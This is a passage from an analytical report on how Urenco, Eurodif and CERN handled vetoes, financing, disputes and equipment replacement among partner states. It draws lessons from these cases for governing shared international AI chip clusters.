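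In practice the two levels overlap. The board can sign a contract with a Japanese utility, for example, but the governments control exports of enriched uranium. Shareholders also nominate directors, so an owner can argue its position through them before an issue reaches the committee. The treaty also lets the committee decide how to respond to technical or economic developments that could significantly affect the business. A government that wanted to influence decisions about a new generation of centrifuges could try to use that clause.

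The governments kept tighter control over the first machines. Until Urenco had built its first 350 tonnes of yearly capacity, the committee also had to approve any clauses with major financial consequences in the main contracts between the joint enterprises. That capacity equals 350,000 separative work units (SWU) a year in the units Urenco uses today, or about 2% of its 2025 capacity of 17.2 million SWU.

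The treaty also covers disagreements about paying for new capacity. Suppose Dutch power stations order more enrichment than Urenco can supply, and the company and the other two governments won't finance all the extra centrifuges. Urenco must still meet the order if the Netherlands, or companies there, provide the rest of the money. A partner can therefore decline to pay for an expansion without being able to block it. Neither Belfield's plan nor the Forethought draft treaty has an equivalent rule for new chips.

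A similar rule applies to research. A government that wants a new commercial centrifuge programme must first offer it to the joint company. If the company hasn't accepted within four months, the government can go ahead alone, but it must offer the company the results before using them.

Other disagreements can go to arbitration, where a panel decides by majority. But the arbitrators rule on what the treaty means and how it applies, so they would have no obvious reason to overrule a government that voted against an export. Any government can also keep a dispute out of arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

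### The quarrel over Brazil

The partners' most serious early quarrel was over exports to Brazil. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear reactors, and Urenco was to enrich uranium for them. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Many Dutch politicians feared that Brazil would extract plutonium for bombs from the spent fuel. They wanted stricter guarantees than the Germans and the British did, and the dispute lasted several years before the Dutch government consented.

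The dispute spread to the expansion of Almelo because Urenco wanted the new capacity partly to supply Brazil. The treaty clearly gave the Dutch a veto over the export, and there was little point in building centrifuges for a customer that Urenco might not be allowed to supply. It is uncertain whether the dispute delayed construction, or for how long.

So a partner that can veto sales can also block new equipment when the owners need that equipment for one particular sale. The clause that lets a partner pay for an expansion on its own would not have helped Germany here, because it applies only to customers inside the three countries. Similarly, if every owner of a shared AI cluster had to approve each outside user, one owner could block new chips by refusing the customer who was going to pay for them.

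The Netherlands also hosted the Almelo plant, so any enlargement needed Dutch permits, and the treaty could not have overridden a refusal. Since the Gronau plant opened in 1985, Urenco has had a site in each founding country and can expand in one if it runs into trouble in another.

### New countries, new treaties

Each time Urenco wanted to take its technology to a new country, the governments had to negotiate another treaty. The Treaty of Washington, signed in July 1992, allowed the company to transfer secret information to the United States for a plant there. Its preamble, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), describes a joint venture using the centrifuge process of the three European countries. The American government accepted the same conditions as under the Treaty of Almelo.

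The American regulator didn't license the plant at Eunice until 2006, and production began in 2010, so the treaty was one step in an eighteen-year process. The current licence runs to 2040, when the United States can reconsider hosting the plant, whatever condition the centrifuges are in.

The French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, wanted centrifuges for the plant that would replace Eurodif's. It became an equal owner, with Urenco, of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes the centrifuges, but not a shareholder in Urenco itself. The two companies remained competitors in selling enrichment. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France approved this arrangement in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005.

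The text in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) creates a second committee with one member from each of the four governments. Its decisions, like the first committee's, must be unanimous. It must approve changes in the control of ETC, new sites for its factories, and transfers of its technology to other countries.

The most important clause for replacement rounds provides that nothing in the treaty may hinder the right of Urenco and Areva to buy new centrifuges from ETC in whatever quantities they "certify is necessary" for their enrichment operations. The companies decide how many they need, and the treaty gives no government a vote. After three decades of joint ownership, the governments had agreed in writing to keep routine equipment purchases out of their bargaining.

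The Treaty of Cardiff took effect in July 2006 for thirty years. After that it renews automatically every ten years, unless one of the governments gives at least a year's notice that it wants to leave. A centrifuge that Urenco installs in 2026 could easily still be running when the first term ends in 2036. The four governments will have to decide by the summer of 2035 whether they still want the arrangement, whatever condition the centrifuges are in.

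### The expansions since 2023

For years Urenco had little reason to buy many more centrifuges. *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a brochure from the Dutch anti-nuclear organisation Laka Foundation, describes large overcapacity in the enrichment market and shrinking orders for Urenco. Long-lived equipment has a drawback in such a market, because its capacity remains after demand falls.

Demand recovered as governments returned to nuclear power and Western countries tried to stop buying Russian fuel. By the end of 2025, Urenco had orders worth €21.3 billion, some of them stretching into the 2040s, and it was building at three sites:

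- At Eunice, it started three new cascades in 2025, as part of an expansion of about 15%.
- At Almelo, it began an eighth hall for SP5 in 2024. In October 2025 it decided to double the expansion, by adding 1.5 million SWU to a site with a capacity of about 5 million. The later phase is due from 2030.
- At Gronau, building work was under way.

Urenco was also refurbishing cascades at all four sites. Its total capacity still fell from 17.3 million SWU in 2024 to 17.2 million in 2025, so the new cascades in New Mexico did not quite make up for losses elsewhere. Because Urenco replaces equipment continuously and piecemeal, its owners never face a single date on which they must renew everything or close.

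The board's investment committee reviewed the further expansion at Almelo, and the full board approved it. The annual report doesn't mention a vote by the governments' Joint Committee. A vote may not have been necessary, because the treaty requires approval for the siting of major new installations, and the governments had accepted the Almelo site half a century earlier.

The board could also pay for new machines from sales and borrowing, so none of Urenco's owners could hold up a purchase by withholding a contribution. In 2025, Urenco's operations brought in €1,047 million in cash, and it spent €616 million on equipment and buildings. AI projects that would depend on governments' money for each new cluster would not have this protection. A shared AI cluster could finance itself as Urenco does only if it sold enough computing, or access to its models, to pay for its next chips.

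Urenco's customers sign long contracts, and an enrichment company that already has orders for the 2040s can plan a hall that opens in 2030 with some confidence. By contrast, even CoreWeave's long contract for A100 chips runs only into 2029.

### The British request of 2026

On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped producing it in 1962 and has depended on the United States since. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, an analysis by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, links the request to doubts about future American supplies rather than to the age of Urenco's equipment.

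The Panel concludes that the treaties give Britain plenty of freedom to enrich uranium for submarines. The Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't forbid making submarine fuel. It also bars the three governments from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but a military plant wouldn't be commercial. The Panel doubts that the partners would let Britain produce military fuel in Urenco's plant at Capenhurst, and expects Britain to build a separate plant with centrifuges from ETC.

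Neither of the two treaty committees has an explicit power to refuse Britain centrifuges for a military plant. But the guarantee of supply in the Treaty of Cardiff wouldn't cover such a plant, so the partners could block the sale indirectly, through ETC. Urenco and Orano own the company equally, and the Netherlands, Germany or France could tell its representatives there to vote against the sale.

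The Dutch government has shown no wish to use it. Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, wrote to parliament on the day of the announcement that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco is obliged to cooperate (*Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). He added that the British plan contributes to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The Panel found it unclear whether anyone had put the British reservation in writing at the time.

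*Den Haag hängt mit drin*, an article in the left-wing German newspaper junge Welt, reports that the Laka Foundation rejects Berendsen's explanation that the treaty left the government no choice. The foundation accuses him of giving up the strict separation between civil and military uses of nuclear energy. According to the article, the Dutch government has given assurances that the military work will take place only at Capenhurst.

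The Netherlands either had no veto to bargain with, as Berendsen's view of the obligation implies, or had one and chose not to use it, at least in public. The Panel expects France to agree as well, because the French plant that uses ETC's centrifuges already supplies uranium for naval reactors. Germany had not commented when the Panel published its analysis. Its government also has less control over Urenco than the British and Dutch governments do, since E.ON and RWE own the German shares.

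## Eurodif: one plant, 33 years and a dispute with Iran

Eurodif's plant in the Rhône valley enriched uranium from 1979 to 2012. Iran owned 10% of the company but never received any uranium from it, and was in dispute with France for twelve years over a loan and cancelled orders. The plant still worked when its electricity use made it obsolete. Its French operator set up a new company with different partners for the replacement plant.

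### A French plant with foreign shareholders

Urenco's three founding countries took part in the first talks about Eurodif. According to Genton's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1980), a report to the French Senate, they left because they preferred centrifuges to gaseous diffusion, the process France had already mastered at Pierrelatte. Sweden also withdrew, leaving France, Belgium, Spain and Italy in the company, which dates from November 1973.

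In gaseous diffusion, compressors push a uranium gas against a porous wall. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they hit the wall more often and a larger share of them pass through. The two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so their speeds differ by only about 0.4%, and a single pass can't raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by more than that. Going from 0.7% uranium-235 to a little over 4% therefore takes at least 430 passes, compared with seven steps in the centrifuge example. Compressing the gas so many times uses a great deal of electricity.

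In 1980 the shares were as follows.

| Shareholder | Share of Eurodif |
|---|---|
| Cogema, a French state company | 36.53% |
| Sofidif, owned 60% by Cogema and 40% by Iran | 25% |
| Two Italian public bodies | 16.25% |
| A Spanish company, mostly state-owned | 11.11% |
| A Belgian company | 11.11% |

Genton lists Cogema's share as 30.53%, but that is a misprint, because the shares add up to 100% only with the 36.53% he uses elsewhere. Including its part of Sofidif, Cogema held a majority of 51.53%.

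Each country could take enriched uranium in proportion to its share. The plant's full capacity was 10.8 million SWU of enrichment a year, enough for about a hundred reactors of the usual French size, so Iran's 10% share would have supplied about ten.

The partners disagreed most about where to build. Genton writes that the Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good as the French one economically and technically, and that Italy offered larger tax breaks. France won because its atomic energy commission, the CEA, was promoting the project and owned the process. French companies then received three quarters of the orders for the plant, which cost 15 billion francs. Genton also saw a benefit for France in not depending on a foreign country for a crucial step in making its reactor fuel, a risk the other owners took on.

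They knew little about the plant either. As Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out, only the host had access to the diffusion technology, so the others could hardly judge whether to invest in something newer. Each of Urenco's founders, by contrast, had brought its own centrifuge.

### Iran's stake and its loan

Iran held its 10% of Eurodif through Sofidif, owning 40% of that company, which in turn owned 25% of Eurodif. Arms Control Today lists Iran among the founders in 1973, but Genton says it joined later, and its agreements with France date from 1974 and 1975.

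The French Court of Cassation's 1989 judgment in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* describes the agreements between France and Iran. The two governments signed a general cooperation agreement in 1974. In two agreements of 23 February 1975, Iran promised to lend the CEA $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Some sources date the loan to 1974, presumably because of the first agreement. Another agreement gave Iran its stake in Eurodif and the right to a tenth of the enriched uranium.

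The CEA was the borrower, although newspapers often call this a loan to Eurodif. Iran could therefore claim its money from the CEA and the French state regardless of how the plant performed.

For a while Iran was set to become a larger partner. In 1975 the Eurodif countries formed a second consortium, Coredif, to study demand and build another diffusion plant if the study justified one, but the partners never built it. According to an American report from 1977, which Barzashka published with *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran held 20% of Coredif directly and Eurodif held 51%. Iran's 10% share of Eurodif would have brought its total interest in the second plant to about 25%.

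Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, bringing its total commitment to $1.18 billion. The first enriched uranium was not due until January 1981.

### From the revolution to the settlement

The government that took power in the 1979 revolution did not want the Shah's nuclear programme. In June 1979 Iran, which had already stopped paying what it owed as a customer and shareholder, told Eurodif that it would take no enriched uranium. Eurodif put its loss at more than 9 billion francs for 1981–90, roughly $2 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

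Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and, in October 1979, obtained an attachment, a court order that froze the loan money the CEA and the French state owed Iran, to secure their claims. Iran argued that the money was immune because it belonged to a foreign state.

The courts took ten years to settle that point. The Paris appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, reasoning that the money would be ordinary public funds once it returned to Iran. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned this in 1984. It held that a state could lose its immunity if the money had gone into the same commercial activity that led to the claim. An appeal court in Versailles applied this rule in July 1986 and kept the freeze, and the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's final appeals in March 1989.

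The governments acted before the case ended. By November 1986, France had agreed to release $330 million as a first stage, according to *Solutions in Sight for Iranian Funds in France, US* (1986) in the Middle East Economic Survey (MEES), a newsletter on oil and finance. Iran's parliament later approved international arbitration over the loan, and by September 1989 France had repaid $630 million, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989).

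French companies had further claims over reactors that Iran had ordered and then cancelled. The reactor builder Framatome won an arbitral award in July 1985 and tried to attach the same loan money as Eurodif. But in February 1991 arbitrators ordered Framatome to pay Iran for an advance and interest, as MEES reported in *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991). Later that year, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991), arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other companies a much larger sum.

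| Date | Payment or award | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Iran undertakes to lend to the CEA | $1 billion |
| 1977 | Iran pays for future enrichment | $180 million |
| November 1986 | France makes its first repayment | $330 million |
| By September 1989 | France's repayments so far | $630 million |
| February 1991 | Award to Iran against Framatome | $110 million |
| October 1991 | Award to three French companies against Iran | $716 million |
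| End of 1991 | France's total repayment, with interest | $1.6 billion |

France and Iran nearly settled earlier, in July 1991, when Iran's foreign minister was in Paris to agree the last details. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites two French newspapers that blamed the halt on a late Iranian request for enriched uranium. Iran had no working nuclear power station, and France had just said it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Arms Control Today, Iran based its demand on the old contract, and France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. The governments settled at the end of the year, and Iran got no uranium.

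Arms Control Today gives $1.6 billion as the total for the loan and interest. If that includes the $630 million already repaid, France still owed about $970 million in 1991. The interest would then be $600 million, or a little over 4% a year in simple interest on the unpaid balance. American interest rates were above 10% for part of that period, so the delay was expensive for Iran. The terms may also have taken French claims into account, which would make this comparison less informative.

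It is unclear what became of the $180 million, since the $1.6 billion apparently doesn't cover it. It is also unclear how much Iran paid the French companies, because an export insurer paid part of their compensation.

The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that Iran still held 40% of Sofidif but, under the 1991 agreements, had no right to the technology or to enriched uranium. Iran still had a right to dividends, but in 2007 France blocked them to comply with a United Nations resolution that froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In a question to the ministry, a journalist mentioned €17–18 million in dividends for 2006, but the ministry didn't comment on the figure.

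### The alleged link to violence

Some accounts link the loan to attacks on French people in the 1980s. When the two governments reached their first repayment agreement in October 1986, pro-Iranian groups were holding French hostages in Lebanon, and bombs had gone off in Paris that year.

French officials repeatedly said they hoped Iran would use its influence to free the hostages once the two countries had settled the loan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. This is good evidence that France expected repayment to help, but much weaker evidence that anyone took hostages to recover the loan.

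Other French officials rejected any link. An envoy named Kemoularia said in May 1986 that the billion dollars had "nothing to do with the hostages", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Asks France for $1 Billion, but Not for Hostages*. His denial is weak evidence, because a government that was paying for hostages would probably have said the same.

When the last French hostages in Lebanon came home in May 1988, unnamed sources told reporters that a settlement of the loan was part of the deal. Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* reports this claim, along with a denial that anyone had paid a ransom. It puts the loan at $2 billion, twice the real amount, so its other details may also be unreliable. The full settlement took another three and a half years, which is another reason to doubt that it was part of the deal.

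Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* gives the most sweeping version, saying that "probably hundreds" of French people died before the countries settled the Eurodif dispute. It also notes that others attribute the Paris bombings of September 1986 to a Lebanese group, the LARF. France suspected an Iranian connection, and in 1987 it wanted to question an Iranian diplomat about bombings in Paris. But even if Iran was involved, the loan would be only one possible motive, since France was also arming Iraq in its war against Iran.

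The loan probably played a part in the bargaining over the hostages. The evidence that it caused the violence is poor.

### Who had a hold over whom

Iran was France's creditor, but it had less leverage than a creditor would normally have because the plant, the uranium and the unpaid loan were all in France. Iran could refuse to pay for orders it no longer wanted, but it couldn't collect anything without French cooperation. Once the courts froze the loan, Iran's claim on France became security for the French companies' claims on Iran.

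The loan was poor security for Iran's promise, which Iran broke in 1979 even though France held $1 billion of its money. The new government had no use for the uranium, and it may not have expected the courts to let companies freeze a debt between states. After the break, though, the frozen money gave Iran a strong reason to keep negotiating.

The shares gave Iran even less. Iran wanted uranium in 1991 and got none, and it did not get its dividends in 2007. Its withdrawal did little visible damage to the plant. Eurodif was still connecting new units in 1980 and reached full capacity in 1982, as planned. It already had firm export contracts for over half of its expected sales. When one partner stopped paying and collecting, the host by default carried on without it.

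The dispute is a warning for anyone joining an AI cluster on another country's territory. The allies Belfield describes could threaten to withhold their next payment, but this would work only if the host needed the money. France, Eurodif's host, had a majority of the shares, the technology and other customers.

### Did the plant's long life keep the dispute going?

Iran could make one of its demands, the 1991 request for enriched uranium, because the plant was still producing it. If the equipment had worn out after five years and nobody had replaced it, there would have been no uranium to ask for and no later dividends.

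The rest of the dispute didn't depend on a working plant. The CEA would have owed the $1 billion even if the plant had closed in 1985, and the French state would still have had to honour its guarantee. Eurodif's claim was for sales it expected to lose over ten years. On the French view, its contract with Iran ended in 1990, 22 years before the plant stopped running.

Framatome's dispute was about reactors in Iran that the parties never completed, so there was no long-lived shared plant to preserve. Yet it began with the same revolution as the Eurodif dispute, led to attempts to freeze the same loan and was still producing awards in 1991. A state guarantee, arbitration clauses and large unpaid sums seem to have been enough to keep both disputes going for twelve years.

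Leaving a shared AI chip facility could therefore be hard even if the chips lose their resale value quickly. Partners could bind themselves with loans and purchase contracts that last longer than the chips. Such contracts might not make partners keep their commitments, though, since Eurodif's did not keep Iran in.

### Why a working plant became obsolete

CPDP's *Le contexte*, part of the file for a French public debate on the plant's replacement, reports that gaseous diffusion needed about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and that the plant at full capacity used the output of three of the four reactors beside it. Areva, the state-controlled group that had absorbed Cogema, said in *EURODIF's uranium enrichment plant ceases production permanently* (2012) that centrifuges use fifty times less electricity, or about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

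At an illustrative electricity price of €40 per megawatt-hour, the power for each SWU would cost €100 at the old plant and €2 at the new one. With the new plant at its full capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, the saving would be about €735 million a year. Areva invested a little over €3 billion in the new plant, so the electricity savings alone would recover the investment in just over four years.

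An owner in that position has good reason to replace equipment that still runs and has customers. According to the debate file, Eurodif's plant supplied about a quarter of the enrichment that the world's reactors needed. In 2026, by contrast, high rents gave the owners of old AI chips good reason to keep them running.

Centrifuges existed before Eurodif was founded, but they didn't always have such a large lead over diffusion. Carbon fibre made them five to ten times as productive, and from the early 1990s they gradually displaced diffusion. France meanwhile spent years on a third method, which used lasers. It worked in principle but was too expensive.

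Building work on the successor, Georges Besse II, began in 2006. Closing the old plant then required a deal with the French electricity company EDF, which supplied its power. Under the agreement, described in Dalton's *Agreement Reached On Eurodif Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2010), Eurodif would run at its technical minimum until the end of 2012. This gave EDF back 1,000 megawatts at once and another 2,000 later, in total a little more than the output of three reactors.

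The plant closed about six months early. The shutdown began on 14 May 2012 and ended on 7 June, so either month is defensible as the closing date. The new plant had been producing since April 2011, but its capacity was only 1.5 million SWU when the old one stopped, and Areva didn't expect it to reach 7.5 million until 2016.

Cleaning up the plant has taken much longer than the changeover. ASNR, the French nuclear safety regulator, reports that the operator spent 2013 to 2016 rinsing uranium out of the diffusion barriers. The decree ordering the operator to decommission the plant came in February 2020, about when the debate file had expected the whole job to be finished.

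### New plant, new partners

Areva put Georges Besse II into a separate company, Société d'Enrichissement du Tricastin, and sold small stakes in its holding company to customers. World Nuclear News' *Suez buys stake in Georges Besse II enrichment plant* says that the stake would secure part of the French utility Suez's supply, and Areva (2009) gave the same reason when a South Korean utility bought one.

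In November 2010, according to Kyushu Electric Power, the holding company's owners were:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| Areva | 88% |
| GDF Suez | 5% |
| Four Japanese companies | 4.5% |
| Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power | 2.5% |

The Italian, Spanish and Belgian shareholders of Eurodif are missing from this list, and so is Sofidif. Belgium may have kept an indirect interest, since GDF Suez owned the main Belgian nuclear utility. There is no sign that Areva turned the others away, and they may not have wanted to invest. Iran could hardly have joined anyway, because France had restricted financial dealings with Iran's atomic energy organisation by 2008, when the holding company was created.

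The newcomers' share has since shrunk. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* lists Orano, Areva's successor, as owning 95% of the holding company. That is an increase of seven points, equal to the Japanese and Korean stakes combined, so those investors have probably sold. The report also still lists Sofidif, thirteen years after the plant closed. Orano owns 60% of it, and the remaining 40% equals the stake Iran held in 2007.

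None of the old partners seems to have used the replacement to get better terms. Their votes in Eurodif gave them no vote in the new company, and Cogema had a majority in Eurodif anyway. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands did have a say, because France needed their consent for the centrifuges under the Treaty of Cardiff. They had pulled out of Eurodif more than thirty years earlier, but controlling the centrifuge technology gave them more influence over the replacement than the old partners got from their shares in Eurodif.

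Eurodif is therefore one example of a host changing its partners when it replaced its equipment. One case is not enough to conclude that replacing equipment usually leads to a change of partners, or that a host with a smaller share or less money could do the same.

The partners had also renegotiated when no further plant was in prospect. Italy originally held 25%, but its nuclear programme ran late and it could not use all the uranium this share entitled it to. While the first plant was still under construction, Italy refused to sign an agreement between the member governments on Eurodif's taxes and safeguards until the others let it cut its share to 16.25%. Cogema evidently took over the difference, as its direct share rose from about 28% to 36.53%.

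## CERN: old machines, new colliders and yearly computer purchases

CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still supplies particles to the laboratory's newest machine. CERN's member states have often spent years arguing over the next machine, but they have never had to replace everything at once. The computers that process the results last only about as long as AI chips, and funding agencies in dozens of countries renew them through yearly pledges that nobody can enforce.

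### How old machines feed new ones

CERN's machines use electric fields to speed up particles and magnets to steer them round a ring. A large ring can't take particles from rest, so a smaller machine has to bring them up to speed first. Herwig Schopper, who ran CERN from 1981 to 1988, explains in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) that the main machines each became a first stage for a later one.

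| Machine | In use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrocyclotron | 1957–1990 | Closed |
| Proton Synchrotron (PS) | 1959 to now | Feeds the SPS and has its own experiments |
| Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR) | 1971–1984 | Closed while CERN was saving money for LEP |
| Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) | 1976 to now | Feeds the LHC and has its own experiments |
| Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP) | 1989–2000 | Removed to make room for the LHC |
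| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 2008 to now | Due for a long upgrade from mid-2026 |

CERN's Proton Synchrotron (PS) is 67 years old and still in use because every later proton machine there has needed it. The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP) ran for only 11 years. It still worked when CERN closed it to reuse its tunnel. Old AI chips have no role like the PS's, because new chips can run without them.

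CERN has also rebuilt parts of the PS since 1959 and added a booster in front of it, much as Urenco refurbishes its cascades.

### Tunnel, machine and detectors

LEP's tunnel has already lasted a quarter of a century longer than LEP. According to Schopper, LEP needed a tunnel of only 20 to 22 kilometres, and CERN chose 27 so that a proton collider could use it later. The extra length was expensive. About five kilometres ran through bad rock under the Jura mountains, where water broke in and delayed LEP by about a year. But Schopper doubts that the member states would have approved the LHC without an existing tunnel.

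The owners of an AI cluster could do something similar by installing more power and cooling than their first chips need. The risk is that they guess wrong about what the next chips will require, as CERN's planners did about space. The planners had hoped to keep both colliders in the tunnel, and Europhysics News (1996) still described a layout with LEP's magnets reinstalled above the LHC's, but there turned out to be too little room.

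The LHC reused an old tunnel, but its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, needed new underground halls. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider gets the green light* says these halls and the new service tunnels were built between 1998 and 2005.

Detectors, the instruments that record the collisions, usually last about as long as their collider. LEP's detectors stopped operating when it did, although the LHC experiment ALICE still uses a large magnet from one of them. The LHC's detectors are getting new inner parts during the upgrade because radiation damages the parts closest to the collisions.

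The detectors also have different owners. LEP's detectors cost about €500 million, of which CERN paid about 15%. Laboratories in the member states paid about half, and other countries paid most of the rest, often by building components at home.

### Voting, paying and leaving

Each member state has one vote in CERN's governing body, the Council, regardless of how much it pays. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, requires different majorities for different decisions.

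| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Admitting a new member | All members |
| Amending the convention | All members |
| Approving a new programme, such as a new machine in a new laboratory | Two thirds of all members, including two thirds of those taking part |
| Setting the scale of contributions | Two thirds of all members |
| Adopting the budget | Two thirds of the members voting |
| Raising a spending limit agreed for a programme's first years | Two thirds of all members, with no participant voting against |
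| Most other matters | A simple majority of the members voting |

Under these rules, no single state can veto a new machine. A state that takes part in at least one basic programme can also stay out of others. It pays nothing towards the programmes it stays out of and has no vote on most matters within them.

CERN's Council can require states that join a programme to stay for a minimum period, and it can cap spending over that period. Any participant can then block an increase in the cap. So a state can't leave before the period ends, but the others can't make it pay for an overrun. None of the AI proposals has a rule like this, although a state might be more willing to commit to two generations of chips if it knew the most it could be asked to pay.

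Each member state's contribution depends on its national income, averaged over three years. A state that joins late must also pay something towards equipment the other members have already bought, which reduces the amount those members owe.

A member state can leave CERN by giving notice, and its membership ends at the close of the following financial year. A state that gave notice in October 2026 would pay until the end of 2027. The convention provides no refund for the machines it helped to buy. If CERN closed, only the states that were still members would share any surplus.

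Most of these rules have applied to Spain, which joined in 1961, left in 1969 and came back in 1983, according to LHC Closer's *CERN Timeline*. It did not need the other members' consent to leave, but all of them had to agree to its return. When it came back, the SPS, which it had not helped to build, had been running for seven years.

Spain then fell behind on its payments, and by 1994 it owed 148 million Swiss francs for 1992 and 1993. Under the convention, a state loses its vote only when its debt exceeds two years' contributions, which is presumably why Spain kept its vote. In June 1994, CERN (1994) announced a settlement. CERN would borrow the missing money from banks, and Spain would guarantee the loans and cover the repayments. In return, the Council cut Spain's contributions by 40% in 1994 and by smaller amounts until 1998. The cuts averaged 23% over the five years.

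The Council gave Spain's economic difficulties as the reason for the discount. But Spain had been the only state to abstain when the Council discussed the LHC in April, and it voted for the LHC at the same June session where the Council granted the discount. This may be a coincidence, but it is also consistent with a bargain.

Britain came close to leaving in the 1980s. In *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (2010), an American Institute of Physics interview, the physicist, who later led CERN, recalls the British inquiry of 1984, which he advised. British science budgets were shrinking while the CERN subscription stayed fixed. The inquiry recommended staying at a lower cost, and Britain obtained a review of CERN's management as one of its terms. Britain could bargain because it could leave, even though this was not a replacement round and the members had approved LEP three years earlier.

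### The 300 GeV programme, approved in 1971

The machine now called the SPS took about ten years to approve. The PS reached a particle energy of 28 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and in 1960 its builders began to discuss a machine ten times as large. CERN published a full design in 1964. The next year the Council approved the ISR and improvements to the PS, but it didn't decide on the larger machine.

Nearly everyone assumed that the machine would stand in a new laboratory in another country, and governments expected the host to gain contracts and prestige. *The difficult decision*, a preliminary historical study (Pestre, 1992), counts 22 offers of sites from nine countries. CERN tried to choose on technical grounds. Three experienced delegates from countries that had not offered a site graded the offers on criteria such as how much rock CERN would have to excavate. The French site scored best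 overall, and every government except France's criticised the report.

Germany and Britain held out at different times and for different reasons:

- In November 1967, a German advisory committee called the design outdated compared with a rival American machine. It dropped most of its objections within a few months.
- In June 1968, Britain, which paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, refused to join. Pestre blames its financial troubles and France's veto on its entry to the Common Market. The site played a part too. In Hansard's *300 GeV nuclear accelerator*, from the record of the British Parliament, a minister answers a suggestion that Britain could pay by spending less on old machines. She points out that the physicists behind it had assumed a British site, which looked unlikely.
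- In December 1969, Germany joined but warned that it would reconsider if the others rejected its site at Drensteinfurt. In January 1970 it asked for the postponement of the meeting at which ministers were to choose. Pestre suspects that it expected to lose.

John Adams, the project's director, proposed building the machine next to the existing laboratory, in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border, and using the PS as its first stage. Adams (1971), in *The European 300 GeV Programme*, says this could halve the original cost and allow experiments to start in the sixth year instead of after eight. Since the saving depended on using CERN's existing equipment, the plan avoided the quarrel over sites.

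Five governments gave up their hopes of hosting the machine, but the physicists rejected Adams's first version, which would have started at 150 GeV, and got a larger ring. The final spending ceiling was 1,150 million Swiss francs over eight years, according to Europhysics News (1976).

Seven of the twelve members supported the plan in December 1970, including Britain, which had a new government. The Council thought seven too few and adjourned. In February 1971 three more joined and the Council approved the plan. Denmark and Greece stayed out, as the convention allowed, without stopping the others.

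If the members had again failed to agree on the new machine, CERN would have carried on with the PS and the almost finished ISR, so the danger was longer-term. The American machine was about to start, and Adams worried that a lasting split between the six states that wanted the new machine and the rest could destroy CERN.

The old PS helped settle the argument because it was worth more in place than a new laboratory elsewhere. An AI cluster's chips could hardly help in this way, but its site might. Partners who already shared a building with a large power supply would have good reason to put the next chips there.

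### The LHC, approved in December 1994

The LHC faced tighter budgets. Until 1981, CERN's budget had grown whenever the Council approved a large new machine. According to Schopper, the Council changed this when it approved LEP, requiring CERN to build it within a constant total budget, whatever went wrong, and every member to take part. Both conditions carried over to the LHC. Because participation was compulsory, members who disliked the LHC could not use their right to stay out of a programme, and the others had a reason to seek everyone's agreement.

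CERN put the cost of the LHC at 2,660 million francs. It could cover most of this from its existing budget, but would be 500 million francs short if it wanted to start experiments in 2002 (CERN, 1994). Countries outside CERN might help, but they were unlikely to say how much until the members had approved the project.

In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 member states voted in favour of building the Large Hadron Collider, while Germany and Britain held back. Five of the 17 still had to check with their governments, so only twelve votes were firm, one short of two thirds of the members. The Council doesn't seem to have tried to outvote Germany, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, or Britain. It kept the session open until both were ready.

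They were holding out for more money from the hosts, France and Switzerland. A minister said the main question was an additional special contribution from these two states (Hansard, 1994). Lyn Evans, who led the building of the LHC, recalls the complaint that the hosts got too large a share of what CERN spent. France had made a formal offer by October. In November the British government said that hosts of such facilities normally paid 10% of a project's cost (Hansard, 1994).

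The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December, six months after the first vote. CERN (1994) and Foà (1995), in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge*, report the terms:

- France and Switzerland would contribute about 200 million francs extra. That is 7.5% of the cost, somewhat less than the British and Germans had called normal.
- Contributions would not rise with inflation from 1995 to 1997, and would then rise by 1% a year, while CERN planned for inflation of 2%.
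- Germany's share, which had been reduced after reunification, would stay at 22.5% until the end of 1998.
- Important budget decisions would need a "double majority", meaning most of the members and enough of them to cover 70% of the budget.

If inflation had run at exactly 2%, the second condition would have cut the real value of contributions by about 12% by 2004. CERN also expected to shrink its staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

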